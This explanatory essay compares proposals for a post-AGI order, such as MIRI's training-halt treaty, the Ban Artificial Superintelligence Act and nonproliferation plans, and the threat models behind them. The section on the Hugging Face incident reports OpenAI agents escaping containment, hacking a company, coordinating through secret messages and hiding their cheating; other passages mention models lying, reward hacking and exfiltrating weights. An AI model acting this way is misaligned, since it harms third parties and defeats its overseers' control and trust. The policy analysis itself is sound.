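# Why proposals for a post-AGI order forbid different things

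## What do these proposals forbid, and what dangers do they have in mind?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses people in all strategically important activities. Researchers, think tanks and legislators have published many plans for a post-AGI order, meaning the rules and enforcement that would keep the world stable once AGI exists or is close. Almost every plan prohibits something, but the prohibitions differ widely. Some authors want to stop everyone from building more capable AI. Others would let governments and companies keep building it as long as terrorists cannot get hold of it. Still others mainly want to prevent any one company or state from having it to itself. An obvious explanation is that the authors fear different things.

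### Five proposals

Five documents from 2025 and 2026 cover most of the range.

- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.
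- Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise their bill to outlaw superintelligence in the United States. Bernie Sanders is a senator and Greg Casar a member of the House of Representatives.
- Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a regime in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.
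- Forethought, a research organisation, published a report on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power over a state.
- AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains Plan A, a scenario that its authors recommend and do not predict, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Most of these texts were written for the approach to AGI, and only some of their bans are meant to continue after it arrives. The Act is the clearest example. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI that would end once a federal regulator had set safety rules. Scher and colleagues would stop development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. Their halt could last for decades, but they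 suggest lifting it when, among other conditions, researchers have a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Plan A has a date in its title, but *Superintelligence Strategy* sets no date for its threat of sabotage. That threat may still not last. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it stays stable only while states can see into one another's AI projects and disrupt them. Forethought's worry about a coup applies after AGI as well as before it.

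None of these plans is in force. When the sponsors unveiled the Act in September 2026, the Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, Fortune, 2026). Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

### What counts as AGI or superintelligence

Two plans that both ban "superintelligence" can ban different machines. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word for AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", which is close to Barnett and Scher's definition. The Act sets a much lower threshold, counting a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most of the other authors would call a system that only matches human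 performance AGI, so the Act's permanent ban covers AGI as well as what they call superintelligence.

Definitions of AGI vary too. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for a system that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Scher and colleagues require only human-level performance, but in every cognitive domain, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

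In practice, several proposals draw the line at the ability to do AI research. They aim to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the better AI speeds it up again. Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop short of that ability. Plan A prohibits rapid explosions of this kind, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Besides superintelligence, the Act bans any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

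Existing systems may already have crossed that line. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen notes that the bill's sponsors say in their own press release that today's models are automating research to build smarter AI, and concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories are developing now. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Whether a doubling is "great" acceleration is debatable, but a ban intended for future systems may have to begin with existing ones.

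### Accidents, misuse and structure

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and where someone could interrupt those steps. "AI might kill a lot of people" is too vague to be a threat model, because a legislator couldn't tell from it what to ban. A crux is a belief that would change someone's conclusion if it changed. The belief that alignment is difficult is close to a crux for Scher and colleagues. If they thought alignment was easy, they would lose much of their case for a halt of decades, but not all of it, because they expect power concentration, misuse and mass unemployment to need years of work even if somebody solves alignment quickly. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* treats beliefs about questions like how hard alignment is, or who will build advanced AI first, as the "underlying cruxes" between rival approaches to governing AI.

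The usual way of sorting threat models comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts divided the dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when someone fakes a video for political ends. Accidents meant systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology shapes the situation people act in and how that situation shapes the technology.

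Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the next team under the same pressure might well have made the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that a cause is structural when changing one person's conduct would leave the risk about the same.

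Structural harm can occur without a malfunction. Some analysts think AI could make it possible to track missile launchers and submarines that were previously safe from attack. A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might then escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The fighting might involve no AI, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe would still reasonably say that AI had made the war more likely.

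Six years later Shah and colleagues, with Dafoe among them, sorted the dangers into four areas. Misuse and structural risks survive from the earlier scheme. What used to be accidents becomes two areas, according to whether the AI knows what it is doing:

- Misuse: a user deliberately instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might, for instance, give a wrong answer that it knows will survive human checking.
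- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that it did not know needed maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the dealings of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it. The website *Risk Areas*, which summarises the paper, lists the gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions as an example.

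"Knowing" has a very broad meaning here. It covers a bias that a model absorbed in training, and even a sincere belief, learned in training, that some harmful act is good. The DeepMind paper sets mistakes aside early because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary testing and engineering to deal with most of them. It also leaves out structural risks, because these often need new norms or institutions, which are hard for an AI developer to supply.

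Shah and colleagues grouped together dangers that call for similar countermeasures. This makes the areas convenient for comparing bans, but also slightly circular, because when dangers are grouped by remedy, people who fear the same danger will naturally appear to favour the same remedy. They also warn that the areas overlap and leave gaps. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. One of the gaps matters for AI-enabled coups. If the head of an AI company uses the company's own model to take over a country, the act is deliberate, but it falls outside DeepMind's definition of misuse because misuse must go against the developer's intent, and here the developer is the one acting. It is not clearly a structural risk either, since stopping one person might have prevented it.

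Other authors classify the dangers differently. Hendrycks and colleagues group them by who poses them, whether rival states, rogue actors or uncontrolled AI. Barnett and Scher list loss of control (AI disempowering humanity), misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of a harmful order such as a stable global dictatorship. They count a catastrophe that careless people cause by accident as misuse, which Shah and colleagues would not.

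### One pathogen, three bans

Proposals place different prohibitions on an AI system that can help design a pathogen. One forbids training it, another forbids releasing it, and a third forbids any group from controlling it alone. All three are meant to prevent a catastrophe, possibly even the same disease, but each addresses a different way it could come about.

Proposals to forbid training are meant to prevent harm from the AI system itself. In the scenario behind them, a company trains a very capable model, the training leaves it with goals that nobody chose, and the model eventually uses its knowledge of pathogens against people who might get in its way. This could happen without any outsider using the model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a similar but smaller incident that involved no pathogens, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped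 containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to their assignment. A ban on releasing models to the public would not stop agents from breaking out of a test. Scher and colleagues add a practical reason to stop dangerous models from being trained at all. Once one exists, governments have to police its use as well as the training of further ones.

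Proposals that forbid releasing a model are meant to prevent people from misusing a model that does what its user says. Somebody outside the company gets access by persuading the model to bypass its safeguards, stealing the weights, or downloading them if the company has published them. That person then follows the model's advice to make a pathogen and spreads it. A proposal can ban all release or restrict access less severely, such as by limiting the dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Training may continue, and the same knowledge might produce a vaccine. Successful alignment does not remove the danger of misuse and could add to it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although methods without this drawback are possible in principle.

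A ban on sole control addresses a danger that remains even if the model is obedient and no terrorist ever reaches it. The company that controls the model, or the government behind it, has a weapon that nobody else has, and perhaps the only vaccine. It can use this position to make demands. If it makes none, its rivals still cannot be sure of its intentions, and they may rush to build their own weapon or attack the laboratory first, even though nobody wants a pandemic. The ban prevents one group from acting without anyone else's consent, for instance by requiring several parties to approve any use of the model.

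A ban that breaks one chain of events can leave the others intact. Keeping the model from the public doesn't change its goals, and it leaves the company in sole possession of the model. Sharing control by handing out copies can make theft easier. The training ban breaks all three chains as long as it holds, so Scher and colleagues invite people who do not worry about misalignment to support a halt too. But the ban also means giving up the vaccine, which is a large loss to anyone who thinks the model would have behaved well.

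Each chain also has earlier steps. The company may have trained the model, or released it before the safeguards were ready, because a competitor was about to do the same. Bans on racing and deals to slow down together apply to these steps. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal that lets the United States and China take their time without either worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

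The kind of world an author expects partly determines how dangerous sole control looks and whom a ban on it would have to bind. A unipolar world has one dominant power, while a multipolar world has several that can check one another. If one power will dominate whatever happens, the pressing matter is who holds the model and what restrains them. If several powers have similar strength, much more depends on what each does when it suspects that another is about to gain sole control first.

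## Why do proposals about misaligned AI forbid building more capable systems?

People who mainly fear misalignment care much less about who builds superintelligence first than about whether anyone builds it. If nobody knows how to give such a system the intended goals, a careful government's system would be as uncontrollable as a reckless company's. Rules about who may own or use it wouldn't help, so a ban has to apply before training. Scher and colleagues make this argument at length, and their draft treaty of November 2025 would limit training, chips and research on that basis.

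### From an unsolved problem to a halt

Scher and colleagues think the way developers build AI is highly prone to producing agents whose goals conflict with human interests. An automated training process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of weights. The result is so opaque that nobody can say with certainty why the model made a particular choice, or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Nor can anyone edit the weights by hand to give the model a chosen goal. As evidence, Scher and colleagues point out that developers still fail at easier tasks. Users can talk models into producing things that the developers tried to prevent, and models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their assignments (reward hacking).

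A chatbot that lies is mostly a nuisance, so the argument also depends on how powerful AI could become. AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and several companies say they want to build systems that surpass people at every kind of thinking. Such a system, if it had the wrong goals, might permanently disempower humanity, either on purpose, for instance to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues believe humanity would probably survive the other disasters they worry about, including wars and engineered diseases, but they don't believe that about a misaligned superintelligence. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so people could not learn to solve these problems by trial and error.

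A fairly simple rule can be enough if a government acts before a system is trained. It is riskier to let developers train a system, test it and lock it away if it turns out to be dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and the developer may find out too late. A trained model can also do harm through inference (running it after training), so governments would have to control that too. A model that can do AI research is especially hard to control, because it might find more efficient algorithms that make up for any limit on hardware.

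The rule also has to apply everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The case for forbidding more capable systems doesn't require certainty that alignment will fail. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

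A 10% risk justifies doing a great deal, but it doesn't by itself justify a halt. If a licensing system could cut the risk to 1% with few drawbacks, many people would prefer it to decades without progress. Scher and colleagues' case for a halt therefore also depends on the claim that weaker measures would leave most of the danger in place. They believe this because they think regulators and international standards bodies don't know how to align a superintelligence any better than the companies do. Someone who thinks a regulator could recognise a safe system has much less reason to support a halt.

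### Limits on training and chips

The first article of the draft treaty prohibits superintelligence itself, but an inspector can't look into a data centre and see whether the computers are on the way to producing one. The working limits therefore apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model. MIRI gives these lines:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
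- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training that developers give an existing model, for instance to make it reason better.
- Training above 10^22 FLOP needs permission. The developer reports its code, its data and the expected compute to the treaty's technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve. The technical body then watches the run and can pause it.
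- Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission and nobody monitors it.
- Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might own.

Without the separate limit on post-training, a company could spend years improving a large model it had trained before the treaty.

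These limits are so strict that companies had already passed the top one when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect improved algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP better, perhaps much better, by the time a treaty comes into force. The technical body could test new models in secret and revise the thresholds. In an emergency its head could change a key threshold alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless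 the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

The limit on chips is what makes the training limits enforceable. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 useful operations a second at 8-bit precision and half its theoretical speed, the settings Scher and colleagues assume when they price training runs on a newer chip. Sixteen H100s would then need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. That is a long time to hide a training run, and the resulting model would be out of date by the end. But the same 16 chips could reach the 10^23 limit on post-training in about ten weeks, and the 10^22 monitoring line in about one. So the chip rule protects the top limit fairly well and the other two much less, because someone with a small legal cluster could break those two without ever being inspected.

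New chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC's most important machines come from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Scher and colleagues argue that this is necessary even though new chips will soon greatly outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the world's total. Asking owners to hand over their chips voluntarily wouldn't work, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police search for the chips that owners don't hand over, using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers.

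The treaty would leave all these chips in existence, which is one of its weaker points because a country that decided to break the agreement could start a large training run quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild, and everyone else would have time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered this but chose the more permissive version, partly for political reasons and partly so that people could keep using the AI they have. They rely on inspection and on pressure that starts with diplomacy and sanctions and extends to force as a last resort.

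Much AI use and development would stay legal. People could keep using current models. Companies could develop narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis, industrial automation and self-driving cars, and the technical body could authorise special training runs for safety or medical work. A student could train a small model on a gaming computer without telling anyone. The main loss would be the next generations of general-purpose models and any good they might have done. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss and other drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead in AI, the restrictions would hurt industry and financial markets, and governments might abuse some of their new powers.

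### Why research is banned too

A limit on compute works only as long as a dangerous model needs a lot of it, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

Suppose that some dangerous system would need 10^24 FLOP today, which puts it right at the prohibited line. After *t* years of progress at this rate it would need 10^24 / 3^*t*. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 1.2 × 10^22 after four. It reaches the monitoring line of 10^22 when 3^*t* = 100, so

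*t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

From then on anyone could train the system without asking permission, and nobody would have broken a rule.

Governments could lower the thresholds every year, but then they would have to shrink the permitted chip cluster at the same rate. The limit would fall from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would have to start monitoring home computers after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try. If they are right, a halt that doesn't restrict research would either stop working within a few years or require surveillance of everyone who owns a computer.

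A steady threefold fall would be easier for governments to handle because they would see it coming. But the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to the same estimate. Another improvement of that size could come without warning and would reduce the 4.2 years to 2.4. Researchers might also find an alternative to deep learning that needs so little compute that the limits never apply.

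The treaty therefore restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips, ways of making them, and distributed training. Distributed training spreads one training run over many places, which makes the run harder to find. The technical body would supervise some of this work and prohibit the rest. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope to keep the restrictions narrow outside AI even if they must be fairly broad within it. One precedent they cite is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information was "born secret", or classified from the moment someone thought of it.

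Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, few enough for governments to help enforce the ban by interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers among them. Inspectors at the permitted training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

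This ban is still much easier to evade than the one on large training runs. A data centre's electricity use can reveal it, but a researcher can work out an idea on a whiteboard and test it on a small legal cluster. The ban could still be worth having. If it slowed the yearly fall in required compute from threefold to 1.3-fold, the 4.2 years would stretch to about 17.5, though that is short of the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might need.

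The threefold figure describes past progress, and progress may have sped up since. METR estimates, as cited in Reason, that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. If the yearly saving in compute had sped up as much, from threefold to ninefold, the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.1. But the estimate doesn't show whether that happened, because a company's models also improve when it trains them with more compute. The treaty caps compute, so only improvement from better algorithms would undermine its limits.

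### Could AI do the alignment research?

A halt of decades looks excessive to anyone who expects AI to solve alignment. OpenAI's former Superalignment team aimed to automate alignment research, and doing so is a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Relatively few people work on alignment, but a company with an AI as good as its best researchers could run thousands of copies day and night. On this view, stopping just short of AI that can do research means giving up the most likely way to end the halt.

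Scher and colleagues reply that an early AGI might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that a more capable one would be more dangerous to build, which is the risk the research was supposed to remove. The early AGI might also be misaligned. People would then have to get useful work out of an uncooperative system, which researchers in AI control hope to make possible. Scher and colleagues accept that automation might work if a company had a detailed plan and were far more careful than the industry is today. But they still call it an irresponsible gamble, and point out that no company has published such a plan.

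How long a pause needs to last depends much on whether people could check alignment research done by AI. Researchers can test an alignment method on weak systems, but the only way to test it directly on a superintelligence is to build one. If methods that work on weaker systems also worked reliably on stronger ones, AI could do most of the research and a short pause might be enough. Otherwise, thousands of AIs doing the research could produce a convincing but wrong solution, and nobody would find out in time. People who fear misalignment can disagree about which is more likely. Plan A, for example, envisages a delay of only ten years.

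### Banning a capability instead of a quantity

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act instead bases its permanent ban on what a system can do, regardless of how much compute went into it.

The bill's definition of superintelligence seems to have changed during drafting. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September 2026 set the "match or exceed" test. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text they introduced three weeks later requires a superintelligence to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. An AGI that only equalled people would no longer meet this test, but the bill kept the alternative test, the ability to disempower humanity.

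An AGI would probably still be illegal under the bill proposed by Casar and Sanders, which also bans "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait, automating or greatly accelerating AI research, would apply to almost any AGI. Reason reports that another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, or to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The weapons trait has more to do with misuse than with misalignment, so more than one fear motivates the bill. The others fit the misalignment story well, because a system would need those abilities to escape control and then improve itself.

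The proposal uses a compute threshold only for its temporary pause, which according to Stan covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, ten times the treaty's limit. After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Better algorithms don't erode a ban on capabilities, since a system that can automate AI research is illegal whether it took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^21. The bill therefore has less need to restrict what human researchers may study. But a limit on compute is easier to check in advance. A company knows how much compute it will use before it starts training, and an inspector can verify this, although neither can be certain what the model will be able to do. If a forbidden ability turns up afterwards, the dangerous system already exists, which is the situation that Scher and colleagues most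 want to avoid. The bill partly makes up for this by threatening violators with up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A developer who knew that a training run might well produce a forbidden ability would be taking a serious legal risk by going ahead.

### The Hugging Face incident

The sponsors say the danger has already begun to appear. Their main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents, which became public in July 2026. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the agents worked out how to reach the internet on their own. They sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. One of the messages read "We should obey collective". According to Axios, the agents also tried to hide their cheating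 and acknowledged to one another that they were not doing what their human supervisors had asked.

That last detail suggests the agents knew what they were doing, so the incident would count as misalignment under the scheme Shah and colleagues use. The incident also supports the case against relying on access rules, since OpenAI had not released the agents to anyone. The bill would cover a case like this because it bans deploying a forbidden system even within a company.

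It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The agents were trying to get the answers to an assignment, and cheating on a test is very different from disempowering humanity. Someone who doubts the case for a halt could reasonably conclude that OpenAI needs better containment and closer monitoring. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody should trust agents like these with more power, and that containment gets harder as systems become more capable than the people who designed it.

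Some people who work on these systems agree with the bill's sponsors. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, is less sure, saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, but still supports the bill.

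### A ban that covers today's systems

Schlangen's objection in Reason, that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already have, gains force because the bill forbids people to possess or fund such a system as well as to develop or deploy it. A company whose model showed one of the traits would have to remove the ability or give up the model, even if it stopped improving it. Sanders and Casar want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the first trait would be very hard to remove. Much of AI research consists of writing software, so a model that programs well will probably speed up AI research too.

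Supporters of the bill could accept most of this. They want to stop the most advanced development now, and a ban that affected no existing system would not do that. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. But the vagueness is a problem even for someone who wants a halt. Almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence eventually, and a court deciding whether to send an engineer to prison might read the phrase so narrowly that it covered very little. The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves much less to argue about. Many existing models are above it, but they could stay in use because the limit applies to new training runs.

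The objection is a problem for Scher and colleagues too. Their plan depends on stopping before anyone has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, because after that point controls on training are not enough. They wrote in 2025 that their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. If the sponsors of the Act are right that today's models can already "automate research to build smarter AI", that point may have passed. The treaty does provide for inspectors to check that monitored chips are not being used for prohibited research, and these checks could be extended. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that proper controls on inference would have to be more invasive than the already invasive ones they propose.

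A law in one country also has the six-month problem. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement, but the American pause would start immediately, whatever other countries did.

In an interview released in November 2026, Casar later suggested a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Casar called the bill an important priority for the new Congress and said it might attract Republican votes. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna's package of AI regulation includes a similar measure, a temporary ban on recursive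 AI.

A ban of this kind would target the step that Scher and colleagues fear most on the way to superintelligence and leave the rest of the industry alone. It would still need to define "recursive self-improvement", a term that, according to Reason, the Act uses once and never defines. If the law prohibited only AI that improved itself with no people involved, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would make programmers at every laboratory give up tools they use every day.

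## Why do proposals about misuse forbid access and proliferation?

Someone who mainly fears misuse can let those programmers keep their tools. The argument for forbidding access assumes that a model does what its user wants, so it is about as dangerous as the worst person using it. A very capable model is therefore acceptable only if access is limited to people who have earned some trust.

Bans aimed at misuse apply to access and to proliferation, meaning the spread of dangerous capabilities, model weights or chips to more actors. Unlike the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a nonproliferation regime would let companies train better models, but it would control who can use them.

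### When one attacker is enough

Societies usually manage dangerous tools without keeping them from the public. People sometimes use cars to kill, and the police arrest them afterwards. This is tolerable because one murderer with a car can do only limited damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers what would happen if that stopped being true, for instance if do-it-yourself biology tools let anybody with basic training kill millions.

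The philosopher Bostrom defines a vulnerable world roughly as one in which some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation by default. "By default" means under conditions like today's, where states have little ability to police people before they act, global governance is weak, and motives vary so much that a few people would use the technology to destroy. Arresting the culprit afterwards doesn't help if the first attack does the damage.

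Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require material that is very hard to produce, but physics might have turned out differently, so that anyone could make a bomb at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes some of the measures that governments might then try, such as banning all research in nuclear physics or eliminating all glass, all metal or every source of electric current.

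Some arithmetic shows why access matters so much in such a world. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a catastrophic attack in a given year if they had the means, and that *N* people have the means. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*N*/1,000,000).

If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 1% with 10,000 users, 63% with a million, and nearly 100% with ten million. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and vetting would presumably make the 10,000 safer than average as well as fewer. But with any figure above zero, an attack becomes almost certain if enough people have access.

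Bostrom's argument is conditional, because his main aim was not to show that the world is vulnerable. If it is, making it stable in general would take far more preventive policing and global governance than exist now. Keeping one dangerous tool out of most people's hands looks mild compared with watching everybody, provided the tool doesn't spread beyond where governments allow it.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

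*Superintelligence Strategy* contains an unusually clear plan for doing this with AI. The nonproliferation part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy has three elements, which bind different people:

- Compute security binds the companies that sell advanced AI chips and the people who own them. A seller would need a licence specifying the buyer and the intended use, and an owner could not resell or move the chips without further permission. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, could disable chips that turned up in the wrong place.
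- Information security binds AI developers and their staff. They may not let the weights of a catastrophically misusable model get out, whether to a hacker or through a disloyal employee. Publishing the weights would have the same effect as losing them, so the rule leaves no room for open release of such a model.
- Safeguards on use bind the companies that run a model for customers, and through them the customers. The companies would train the model to refuse help with mass-casualty weapons, filter what goes in and out, and reserve the riskiest assistance for people whose identity and purpose they had checked.

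These measures are meant to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from gaining access. Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that Hendrycks and colleagues don't present them as a way to stay ahead of other great powers or to ease the race between them. They address great-power competition with the threat of sabotage. China and the United States could therefore both want nonproliferation, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays from an unofficial dialogue between the two countries on whether they could cooperate against such misuse.

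The three elements don't limit how capable a model may become. They also don't stop the developer or its government from using the model, which is why some critics think access limits concentrate power.

The elements of these proposals depend on one another. A thief who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards that the company applies on its servers, but still needs hardware to run the model, so tracking chips could help. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the size of the Chinese model Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the weights alone would fill 1,400 gigabytes, slightly more than sixteen H100s can hold with 80 gigabytes apiece. A terrorist group would struggle to buy that many chips quietly, although it might be able to rent them.

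### A dangerous model gets cheaper every year

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of the case for worrying about misuse. She agrees that advanced AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that some people will try, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she objects to the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep advanced models from spreading.

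Some policies are about the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time. Those systems need enormous clusters of chips, which governments can find. Preventing terrorism instead means restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. The cost of matching that capability falls very quickly after a company first achieves it, however expensive it was at first.

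Scher and colleagues rely on a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train an equally capable model. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.2 million in four years and $15,000 in eight, even if chips got no cheaper. Running a capable model gets easier too. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

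Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with the enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Actual nuclear nonproliferation never had this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that it was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, though it still required extensive efforts, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

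Scher and colleagues would restrict research to slow the fall in the cost of reproducing dangerous models. Hendrycks and colleagues can't easily do that, because they want the United States to keep competing in AI. The research that improves the best models also makes last year's dangerous model cheaper to reproduce, so progress at the frontier steadily weakens the controls on everyone else.

Toner sees some use for chip controls. They might limit how many companies or states can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop somebody from putting eight in a basement, so they are more useful against a race between states than against terrorism. Toner also finds that many people who argue publicly for nonproliferation are, when pressed, at least as worried about AI takeover, and suspects that they talk about hackers and bioterrorists because it sounds more respectable.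 If that is right, the danger an author names is not always the reason for the proposed ban.

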